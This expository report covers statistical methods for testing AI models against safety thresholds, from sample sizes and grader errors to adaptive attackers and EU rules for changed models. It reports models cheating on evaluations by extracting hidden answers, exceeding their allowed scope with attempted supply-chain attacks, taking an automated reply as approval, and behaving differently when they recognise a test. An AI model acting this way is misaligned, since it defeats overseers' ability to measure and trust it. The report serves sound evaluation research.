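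The developer starts with prior odds O₀ that the model is unsafe. It also sets a loss ratio L, the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio Λ, which is the probability of the test result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Release has the lower expected cost when the new odds, O₀ × Λ, are no more than 1/L. The result must therefore satisfy

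Λ ≤ τ, where τ = 1/(L·O₀)

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. The result must be at least 100 times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one.

For n clean runs, Λ is ((1 − p) / (1 − rp))^n. With τ at 0.01 and r at 0.5, Kaur calculates that a developer needs 915 clean runs for a harm rate p of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000.

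These figures are about twice those from the zero-failure formula, which at 99% confidence gives ln(100)/p, or about 460, 4,605 and 46,052 runs. That formula finds the number of runs at which an unsafe model would have only a 1% chance of a clean result, and it sets no rate for the acceptable model. Kaur's acceptable model also causes harm, at half the unsafe rate, so a long clean series is unlikely under both hypotheses. Each clean run therefore lowers the log odds that the model is unsafe by about p − p/2, or p/2, compared with p if the acceptable model were harmless. In general, the developer needs about ln(1/τ) / (p × (1 − r)) clean runs, where r is the acceptable rate divided by the unsafe rate. If the acceptable rate were a tenth of the unsafe rate, 509 clean runs would be enough at an unsafe rate of 1 in 100.

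The rule makes a developer state its assumptions, but it is easy to misuse. A developer that puts the prior odds of an unsafe model at 1 to 100, with the same loss ratio, gets a τ of 1 and needs no tests. Kaur asks developers to publish L and O₀ alongside the result. It would be safer if a regulator or another outside body set these values.

The sample sizes also assume that no run causes harm. A model that causes harm in 1 in 200 runs, half the limit of 1 in 100, is acceptable but has only a 1% chance of completing 915 runs without causing harm. Each harmful run roughly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, and the tester needs about 139 more harmless runs to offset it. A model exactly at the acceptable rate would need around 3,000 runs on average to reach the required strength of evidence. A sample of 915 runs is realistic only for models that are much safer than the acceptable rate.

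A single failure may even be evidence that a model is acceptable. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. An unsafe model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would fail about five of them and an acceptable one between two and three, so exactly one failure is about seven times as likely from the acceptable model. This reasoning applies only to rates. For a capability threshold, one reproducible success shows that the model has the ability, while the absence of any success may mean only that nobody found the right approach.

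When the harm rate is low, showing that a model meets a limit can take an impractical number of runs without a failure. None of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has more than 2,100 items, and a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would complete AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time. Kaur treats 100,000 independent runs as a plausible ceiling. Testing for a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 would require 921,028 runs, so a developer worried about harm that rare needs other kinds of evidence.

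### Certification by Hoeffding's inequality

Some proposals use a cruder bound that applies to more kinds of data. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a regulator set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs, and that the developer then show that its system stays within both. Their method takes a sample of inputs, makes small random changes to each, such as adding glare to a camera image, and estimates how often the changes cause a mistake. It averages these estimates and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which states that the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 falls short of the true mean by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²).

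Hoeffding's inequality works for any score with a fixed range, so it can handle averages that the binomial formula can't. For a plain count of failures, however, it requires many more runs. To support "under 1 in 20" at 95% confidence with no failures, a tester would need e^(−2n × 0.05²) to be at most 0.05, which takes n = 600 runs, compared with 59 using the binomial formula. After 200 runs with no failures, Hoeffding's upper bound on the failure rate is still 8.7%, whereas the exact binomial bound is 1.5%.

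Hoeffding's inequality requires more runs than the exact bound because it has to cover the most variable case, in which outcomes split evenly between 0 and 1, and rare failures vary far less than that. Halving the limit quadruples the number of runs under Hoeffding's inequality but only about doubles it under the exact bound, so the difference grows as limits get stricter. Levy and Perl take aviation's one-in-a-billion limit as a model. Showing with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in a billion per run takes about 4.6 billion runs without a failure under the exact bound, and about 2.3 billion billion under Hoeffding's inequality. At a million runs a second, the first test would take 77 minutes and the second about 73,000 years.

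Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is "notoriously conservative" and could lead developers to retrain or abandon safe systems. A developer that counts yes-or-no failures has no reason to use it, since the exact bound relies on the same assumption that runs are independent. The method's estimates for individual inputs also assume that the system's confidence scores follow a normal distribution once transformed. For language models, that assumption often fails when the changes to the input are typing errors, and the formal guarantee does not hold without it.

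### Power and equivalence in uplift studies

Capability thresholds for weapons often depend on how much a model helps people. Researchers measure this in uplift studies, which compare people who use the model with people who have only conventional tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that such studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm.

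One recommendation is that researchers first choose the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, then recruit enough people to have at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. This chance is called the study's power. Researchers would keep the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

The number of people a study needs depends heavily on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. In the earlier example, a model raised novices' success rate at a laboratory procedure from 10% to 20%. To detect such a rise with 95% power, a one-sided test needs about 275 people in each group. At 80% power, a common choice elsewhere, it needs about 157 but would miss one such effect in five. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold gain as an example of an effect worth detecting. Detecting a rise from 10% to 50% at 95% power would take only about 26 people per group, though a study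 of that size would usually miss a doubling. Developers whose thresholds refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help have to define that help as a number before they can plan the study.

A study may find no statistically significant effect because it was too small. If 3 of 30 people succeed without the model and 6 of 30 succeed with it, the difference is not significant at the 5% level. The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 5 percentage points fewer successes to 25 points more, so the model may help a great deal. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to use an equivalence test before they claim safety. Researchers set a margin in advance, say 10 points, and claim that the model makes no important difference only if the whole interval lies between −10 and +10. The example study fails this test. A study with about 235 people in each group would have a 95% chance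 of passing if the model truly made no difference.

Under an equivalence rule, a developer can't benefit from running a weak study, because it has to recruit more people to improve its chances of avoiding safeguards. If a rule triggers safeguards only when an effect is statistically significant, recruiting fewer people improves a developer's chances of avoiding them.

### Extrapolating to rare failures

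Developers cannot run a billion tests before each release, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from smaller samples. One option is to estimate the probability that each prompt causes a failure, rather than record only whether it did. A model that refuses a request once may comply on the thousandth attempt, and that small probability is evidence of risk even when the test records no failure.

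In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated this probability for each prompt in a sample and studied how the highest values grow with the number of prompts. They found that the negative logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts rises tenfold. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 produces a harmful reply with probability 0.001%, and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 0.01%. The negative logarithms are 11.5 and 9.2, a factor of 0.8. Applying the same factor twice more gives 5.9, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should have a probability of about 0.28%. In practice, the researchers fit a line through the ten highest values in the sample.

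In one set of experiments, researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast how likely the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce a harmful reply. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful reply, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful reply.

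The forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same population as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt to the model. It also assumes that the pattern in the top ten continues well beyond the sample. Nobody can check this without running the larger test that the method is meant to replace.

Other researchers make failures more common during the test and then correct for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first showed that testing one reply per request can miss many failures. The open model Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was tested once. With 10,000 replies per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

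Researchers used importance sampling to estimate the rate of harmful replies from fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activations so that it complied more often, then weighted each harmful reply by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's. If 250 of 500 replies are harmful and their weights average 0.0002, the estimated rate for the original model is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A direct test would need about 30,000 replies, none of them harmful, to show that the rate was below that figure. The method's estimates matched those from direct tests that used 10 to 20 times as many samples.

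This method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack, and a reliable automated judge of harm. The altered model also has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it rarely produces one type of harmful reply, a sample of 500 may contain none, and the estimate will probably be too low. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and shift the testing budget towards unfinished replies that look more likely to end in a failure.

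For still rarer events, the estimate can vary considerably with the method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several methods on very small models, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another method tended to overestimate, so it did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates. The paper's own method splits a rare event into stages. For example, six stages with a 1-in-10 chance each give a probability of 1 in a million. This method had less bias and did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally.

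An estimate of zero is the most dangerous result for a safety limit, because a developer could mistake it for proof that the limit is met. I would trust these techniques more to warn of a problem than to rule one out.

If an estimate could be off by a factor of ten, it must be far below the limit to show that the limit is met.

### Where attackers break the sampling model

All these calculations assume that test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the model will receive later. But attackers look for prompts that work, and one type of prompt can succeed almost every time even when the average success rate across a pool of questions is low.

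A model that fails in 1 of 20 independent attempts has a 95% probability of failing at least once in 59 attempts, by the same calculation used in the zero-failure test. A limit on the failure rate per question therefore offers little protection against someone who can ask many times, unless the developer also detects and blocks repeated attempts.

Attackers also learn from each reply, so testers who imitate them can't count every prompt as a separate run. If an expert sends 100 prompts and bases each one on the last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. A second trial must start fresh, with a different operator or random seed and nothing learned from the first. A developer that reported "no failures in 100 runs" from one such campaign would claim an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, but the exact bound from one clean trial is 95%.

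A few campaigns can still provide strong evidence if they distinguish well between safe and unsafe models. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one, and three independent failures raise the ratio to 729, far above the 100 that the earlier release rule required. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, five failures give a ratio of only about 7.6. Testers can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by running the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability, but the estimate will be too high if the model under test recognises the evaluation and behaves differently.

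*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that a statistical bound covers only behaviour during the test, and that an attacker can wait until the system has passed and then change its behaviour.

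## Why results change with the prompt, the test setting and the model version

A bound on a failure rate applies only to the prompts, settings and model version that the tester used. Kaur argues that a harm rate can change even when the model stays the same, because it also depends on how testers try to bring out the harm, how they score replies, what kind of attacker they assume and how they choose prompts.

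### Averages and clustered prompts

Suppose a model is tested on 100 restricted questions. It never answers 95 of them, but it answers each of the other five 60% of the time. Its average rate is 5 × 60% / 100 = 3%, which is under a 5% limit. If a tester asks every question ten times, the model will give about 30 answers in 1,000 runs. The exact binomial test allows up to 38, so the model passes about 99% of the time. Yet anyone who asks one of the five questions twice has an 84% chance of getting an answer. If all five concern the same poison, the model has almost no protection on that subject.

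A developer can catch this by adding a limit for single questions or topics, for example that the model may answer any one question at most 20% of the time. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 14 runs per question in which the model never answers, so a set of 100 questions would need 1,400 runs.

Repeats are useful for judging a single question, but they add much less to an estimate of the average. If a model has refused a question nine times, a tenth refusal is hardly news. Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 if every prompt has the same failure rate and 1 if each prompt always produces the same outcome. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives the usual approximation, which comes from survey research. For m runs per prompt,

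design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information. Suppose a tester runs 20 prompts ten times each and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 200 runs carry as much information as about 36 independent ones. If no run fails, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 1.5% for 200 independent runs but is about 8% for 36, which is too high to support a claim of "under 5%".

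| How the tester spends 200 runs | Effective runs if ρ = 0.1 | if ρ = 0.5 | if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, once each | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 40 prompts, 5 times each | 143 | 67 | 43 |
| 20 prompts, 10 times each | 105 | 36 | 22 |
| 10 prompts, 20 times each | 69 | 19 | 11 |

More repeats can't make up for too few prompts. With 20 prompts and a ρ of 0.5, the effective sample size never exceeds 20 / 0.5 = 40, however many times each prompt is run.

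Suppose the 100 questions in the example of the model with five bad questions are typical of a much larger pool, in which 1 question in 20 gets an answer 60% of the time. The ρ for this pool is 0.59. A tester who draws 20 questions at random and asks each one 10 times has a 36% chance of drawing no bad ones and recording 200 clean runs. If the tester instead asks 200 different questions once each, the chance of a clean result is only 0.2%.

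Measured correlations vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 responses gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark with about 45 questions built from each rule, the correlation between results on questions from the same rule was close to 0.9. This reduced the effective sample size roughly fortyfold, to about 130, and widened the margin of error for a model with 75% accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. With the wider margin, the differences between three leading models were no longer statistically significant.

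The most extreme case is "temperature 0", a setting at which a model picks the most likely next word and so gives nearly the same reply every time. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, ran 225 short scenarios 30 times each at this setting. Treating the 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. These three benchmarks don't measure refusals or dangerous abilities, so a developer should calculate ρ from its own safety tests and publish it with the number of prompts.

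### Rates per run and per campaign

A model that fails in 1% of runs has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of failing at least once in 100 independent runs. A limit therefore has to specify whether it caps the failure rate per run or the chance of any failure across a given number of runs.

Whether a limit applies to each run or to a whole campaign of attempts should depend on how the harm arises. Each dishonest answer does its own damage, so the per-run rate multiplied by the number of replies gives the total number of harmful answers. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one success. For that kind of harm, the limit should cap the chance that any attempt in a campaign succeeds. It should also state how many attempts a campaign includes, whether the attacker may learn from earlier replies, and whether the developer's monitoring can cut the attacker off.

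A 5% limit on an attacker's chance of success is much stricter when it applies to 100 independent attempts combined than when it applies to each attempt. To meet the combined limit, the success rate per attempt must be below about 0.05%, or 1 in 1,950. Showing this takes about 5,800 attempts with no successes, compared with 59 for a limit of 5% per attempt.

Converting between the rate per run and the rate per campaign also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. In the set with five bad questions, an attacker who picks one question at random and repeats it 100 times succeeds 5% of the time. An attacker who asks each of the 100 questions once succeeds 99% of the time. The average rate per run is 3% in both cases, so testers need to run whole campaigns if the limit applies to campaigns.

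With agents, a single run may already contain hundreds of actions, and the result depends on when the tester stops it.

### How cheating changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

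| How METR scores a run with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

If a framework set a capability threshold at 50 hours, Sol would be under it by METR's standard rule and far over it if cheating counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating would not settle whether Sol had crossed the threshold, partly because doing so left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

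None of the three rules is right for every purpose. Scoring a run with a stolen answer as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but scoring it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to work out the answer itself. For a behaviour limit, the cheating itself is the event to count. A developer should choose the rule before testing, because the choice changed Sol's result by a factor of more than 20.

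METR considered none of the figures robust. It used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

Cheating is common enough that every developer needs such a rule. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found cheating in all five models it examined on hacking tasks. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Sol's rate was 12.6%. If AISI ran Sol about as often as GPT-5.4, chance could easily explain the difference between their rates.

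### How the setting changed GPT-6 Astra's attack rate

In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether models go outside the scope of a hacking exercise. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) examines how often the model attacks outside software projects by inserting malicious code into them, which is called a supply-chain attack. AISI ran 100 simulated scenarios five times each. The model had to solve a difficult challenge on a specified network, where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the responses of every system the model touched, so no real systems were at risk.

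GPT-6 Astra reached the final stage, trying to deliver the malicious code, in 29.2% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol got that far in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. It had also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters meant to block such activity, so these rates describe the models' own behaviour, not what a customer would experience.

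Clustering doesn't explain the difference between Astra and Sol. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario (ρ) were 0.5, 500 runs at five per scenario would give about as much information as 167 independent runs. Astra's margin of error would grow from 4 to 7 percentage points, still well below the 23-point gap between the two models. It is less clear how far the absolute rates apply elsewhere. AISI generated the scenarios with guidance on what was likely to provoke the behaviour, which would tend to raise the rates. Some runs reached the 200-turn limit while the model was still struggling to create a fake account, which lowered them.

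Adding one sentence to the instructions greatly reduced how often Astra carried out the attack. The original instructions listed the networks that were in scope, and the internet was not among them. With those instructions, Astra carried out the attack in 26 of 50 runs (52%) across the ten scenarios that had provoked this behaviour most in early testing. After AISI added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", the count fell to 4 of 49 (8%). If the limit were 20%, for example, the same model would exceed it with the original instructions but not with the revised ones.

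The software around the model probably affected the results too. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received an automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. AISI's harness sends that message by default, and there might well have been fewer attacks if the automated reply had been "no".

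OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also reported that in realistic browsing and workplace settings, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls. The tests put the models in different situations, so these results don't contradict AISI's. But if a limit on "unauthorised actions" didn't name a test, OpenAI could cite 0% and a critic could cite 29%.

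Sometimes a score changes because the developer had misconfigured the test. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, for this reason in September. A developer that finds such an error after a release decision has to work out whether the corrected score would have changed that decision.

### Errors by automated graders

People can't read hundreds of thousands of replies, so developers usually have another language model grade them. A grader makes two kinds of error. It may flag a harmless reply, with probability f, or miss a harmful one, with probability m. If the true failure rate is p, the measured rate is

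p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

A grader that flags 2% of harmless replies (f) and misses 10% of harmful ones (m) can make a model seem to exceed a 5% limit when it doesn't. If 3.5% of the model's replies are harmful, the measured rate is 3.15% + 1.93% = 5.1%. If a grader never flags harmless replies but misses 40% of harmful ones, a model with a true rate of 7% has a measured rate of 4.2% and seems to pass. A tester who knows f and m can correct the measured rate with (measured rate − f) / (1 − f − m), which turns the 5.1% back into 3.5%.

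False flags matter more as limits get stricter. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the grader flags 2% of harmless replies, even a perfect model will appear to produce harmful replies at 20 times the limit. Human reviewers can solve this by reading every flagged reply, about 200 in a test of 10,000. Harmful replies that the grader missed are harder to find because they are among the thousands it passed. If reviewers read 300 of those and find nothing harmful, up to 1% of the passed replies could still be harmful, which is ten times the limit.

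Asking the same grader to rate a reply again helps very little, because a grader that misreads a reply once will usually misread it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item from each of a range of models. On one benchmark, the correlation between repeated ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Checking ratings against human judgement is more useful, and Souly and colleagues did this for the graders in AISI's test.

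The grader's instructions also help define the limit. As Kaur notes, a stricter grader that flags borderline replies produces a higher harm rate from the same model. A developer that changes its grader between two model versions can't tell whether the model or the grader caused a change in the rate, unless it regrades the old replies with the new grader.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. It might refuse more often because it predicts that someone will read its replies, or attack more readily because it classifies the target as fake.

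Suppose the limit is a 5% failure rate, and a model fails in 3% of runs and recognises half of the runs as tests. If all the failures came from the runs it didn't recognise, its failure rate in those runs was 6%, which is above the limit. If they all came from the runs it recognised, its rate in the others was 0%. Testers should report the two rates separately, because the overall rate is 3% in both cases. Even then, recognition may not explain a difference between the rates, because the recognised runs may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being more obviously dangerous.

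Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, and it sometimes cited the simulation as a reason for attacking. Souly and colleagues think the belief that it was in a simulation may have caused some of the attacks, but they can't say how many. Astra also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its evidence that it was in a simulation was false. For example, it claimed that a file's hash (a string of characters that identifies the file) was fake because it had 63 characters, when it had 64. So the stated reason may have been an excuse rather than the cause.

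AISI's tools sometimes missed Astra's remarks about the simulation when they analysed whole transcripts, so researchers began to assess each message separately. They also gave the simulating model tools to handle details it had got wrong, such as hashes, and let it go back and correct its mistakes.

Such methods depend on the model writing down its suspicions. OpenAI's system card for Astra, which describes the model's tests and results, uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how the model is graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI revised the card to emphasise that it measures only the metagaming that appears in the model's written reasoning. A low measured rate could mean that the model rarely thinks about its graders or that it doesn't write such thoughts down.

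METR was reassured that Sol's cheating was fairly overt and that OpenAI detected and reported other misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR could become more concerned if future models displayed far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. Fewer recorded exceedances from one version to the next are therefore ambiguous unless the developer can show that its ability to detect them has kept up.

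### When an old result stops applying

A model version is a set of trained weights plus its system prompt, tools and safeguards. Developers change all of these, often without changing the product name. Further training produces a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), which may have new abilities or refuse less often. A new system prompt can change behaviour as much as AISI's added sentence did. New tools let the model do things it could previously only describe, and a weaker filter lets through replies the old one blocked.

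Two versions of Astra show that a new version can matter even when both pass the same test. AISI's Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The newer Astra was much faster and cheaper, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168 per run against 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If a threshold had allowed 24 hours or $200 per attempt, GPT-6 Astra would have failed in at least half of its runs, and a developer that used its result to judge GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have missed that the newer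 version crossed the threshold.

The test itself also needs a version number. In AISI's test network, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI plans to correct the starting position, and results from the corrected network won't be directly comparable with the current ones. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no security staff to respond to an attack, and one of Windows' protections was off for technical reasons.

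Testers sometimes apply an earlier result to a new model version, because repeating every test after every small change would be wasteful. METR had found that further small developments of models like GPT-5 were unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating without control. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that this finding still held, because it saw no risk-critical changes in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it was able to act on. METR also measured the new model's time horizon as 2 hours 42 minutes, which was in line with the existing trend. Adding a smaller test like this is sensible because it could show that the argument that nothing important has changed is wrong.

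An old baseline can also become invalid when people change how they use a model. Zhu and Chang tested a fault detector on a simulated system with no faults, under three levels of demand. They had calibrated the detector at the middle level, where it raised no alarms in 15 checks. At the other two levels, it raised false alarms in 29 of 30 checks. They recommend treating such an alarm as a reason to recompute the baseline, not as evidence of a fault. Likewise, a developer that sees refusals drop after launching in a new country should first check whether users are asking different questions.

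### The EU's rules for changed models

The EU's Code of Practice turns some of this into obligations. Under Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's chapter, a signatory must update its Model Report, the document in which it justifies the risks to the AI Office, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The examples include:

- a condition that the report itself listed as one that would invalidate the justification
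- a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other products
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- new evidence that the earlier tests were a poor guide to the real world, or much better test methods

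A signatory that deliberately changes a model must finish the updated report and the full risk assessment behind it before putting the change on the market. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them. It must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming the update, although the office may allow up to 15 business days if the signatory is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report.

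Signatories must also provide an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk. Between full assessments, they must run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, such as a date, a stage of training or an expansion of user access.

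The chapter's weak point is that it doesn't define "material". Suppose a company adds a web browser to a model on March 1 and treats the change as immaterial. On March 20, a tester finds that the model now answers 6% of restricted questions, up from 2%. If the change was material, the company was in breach from March 1. If the company had no reason to expect an effect, it can argue that its duty to update began on March 20. Records of a quick test on February 28 would help settle which date applies.

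The category of "similarly safe or safer" models lets companies avoid repeating work for minor variants. A company compares the new model with a safe reference model, for which the AI Office has usually received a report after a full assessment. A model that was on the market before the chapter's publication can also serve. The company must know the reference model well and have no other reason to doubt that its risks are acceptable. The new model then qualifies for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

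1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities, apart from a negligible margin of error. Minor increases are allowed if they don't materially raise the risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference that it could expect to raise the risk materially.

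A model that qualifies doesn't need independent outside testers. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to do the work it skipped.

This design appears to limit gradual drift, because a model released since the chapter's publication can serve as a reference only if it has completed the full assessment. A version that skipped parts of it shouldn't qualify. Otherwise, version B could serve as the reference for C, and C for D, and the total increase could be large even if each step was small.

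The second condition is hard to meet statistically. Suppose both versions truly score 50% and the company wants to show that the new one is no more than 2 points higher. To show this with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success, it needs about 7,700 independent answers from each version, though fewer if both answer the same questions. The scores must also pass on every benchmark. With no margin, an exact copy of the reference would score at or below it on all of ten independent benchmarks only about once in 1,000 tries. The size of the "negligible" margin therefore largely determines which models qualify, and the chapter leaves the company to justify it.

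### Repeated tests and false alarms

Each new model version needs its own test, and each test can give a false alarm. If a developer tests ten versions, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. This assumes that the errors are independent and that every version is exactly at the limit, where false alarms are most likely. Near-identical versions tested on the same prompts tend to give false alarms together, which lowers the chance of at least one.

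The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Each of the ten versions then has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, and the total chance stays below 5%, but the developer misses more models that really are over the limit. With 200 independent runs and a limit of 5%, a tester normally needs 16 failures to show that a model exceeds the limit, and needs 20 after the correction. A model with a true failure rate of 8% reaches 16 failures in 54% of tests but reaches 20 in only 18%. To get back to 54%, the developer would need about 450 runs per version.

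Retesting is often a better use of runs. Suppose the developer keeps the 16-failure rule but confirms an alarm only if the version also reaches 16 failures in a fresh set of 200 runs. The chance of a confirmed false alarm across ten versions falls to about 2%, while the developer still confirms 29% of models with a true failure rate of 8%. Only the versions that raised an alarm need the extra runs. In the meantime, the developer should treat the first alarm as a reason for caution, because the retest will often miss a model with a true failure rate of 8%.

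Wrongly passing a version benefits the developer. If ten versions all have failure rates exactly at the 5% limit and each takes a 59-run test with no failures allowed, there is a 39% chance that at least one passes. The developer could then release that version with a seemingly valid certificate. Requiring 104 clean runs from each version would keep this chance below 5%.

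## How developers turn uncertain results into a decision that a threshold is crossed

Even a well-designed test can produce a result that is consistent with the model being on either side of a threshold. Whether the developer declares a crossing then depends on how much certainty it requires. Developers have required different levels of certainty for different models, and sometimes for two thresholds in the same document.

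### Four decision rules

Suppose a model crosses a threshold once it can complete half of a large pool of hacking tasks on its own. The developer draws 100 tasks at random and runs each once, and the model completes 45. By the exact bounds, its true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 54%. If the developer considered every rate equally likely before the test, there is about a 16% chance that the true rate is 50% or more.

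| Rule | The developer declares a crossing when | Tasks completed, out of 100 | Verdict on 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The test rules out a true rate below 50% | 59 or more | Not crossed |
| Probability | A true rate of 50% or more is likelier than a lower one | 51 or more | Not crossed |
| Precaution | The test can't rule out a true rate of 50% or more | 42 or more | Treated as crossed |
| Alert | The score reaches a warning level set in advance | 30 or more | Alert already reached |

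The developer set the alert level at 30 because it tests every three months and has never seen the score rise by more than 12 points between tests. A model that scores below 30 should therefore still be below 42 at the next test. Some developers treat an alert as crossing the threshold, while others use it only to start further tests and work on safeguards.

If successive versions scored 33 in March, 45 in June, 54 in September and 62 in December, the alert rule would trigger in March, the precaution rule in June, the probability rule in September and the proof rule in December. The developer could release several models in those nine months.

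As with uplift studies, a developer that waits for proof that a threshold is crossed benefits from testing less. With only 20 tasks, it would not declare a crossing until the model succeeded on 15 (75%), while a developer that takes a precautionary approach would declare one at 6 (30%).

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI applied the precaution rule in February 2026 to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it released as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached this level but could not rule out that it did.

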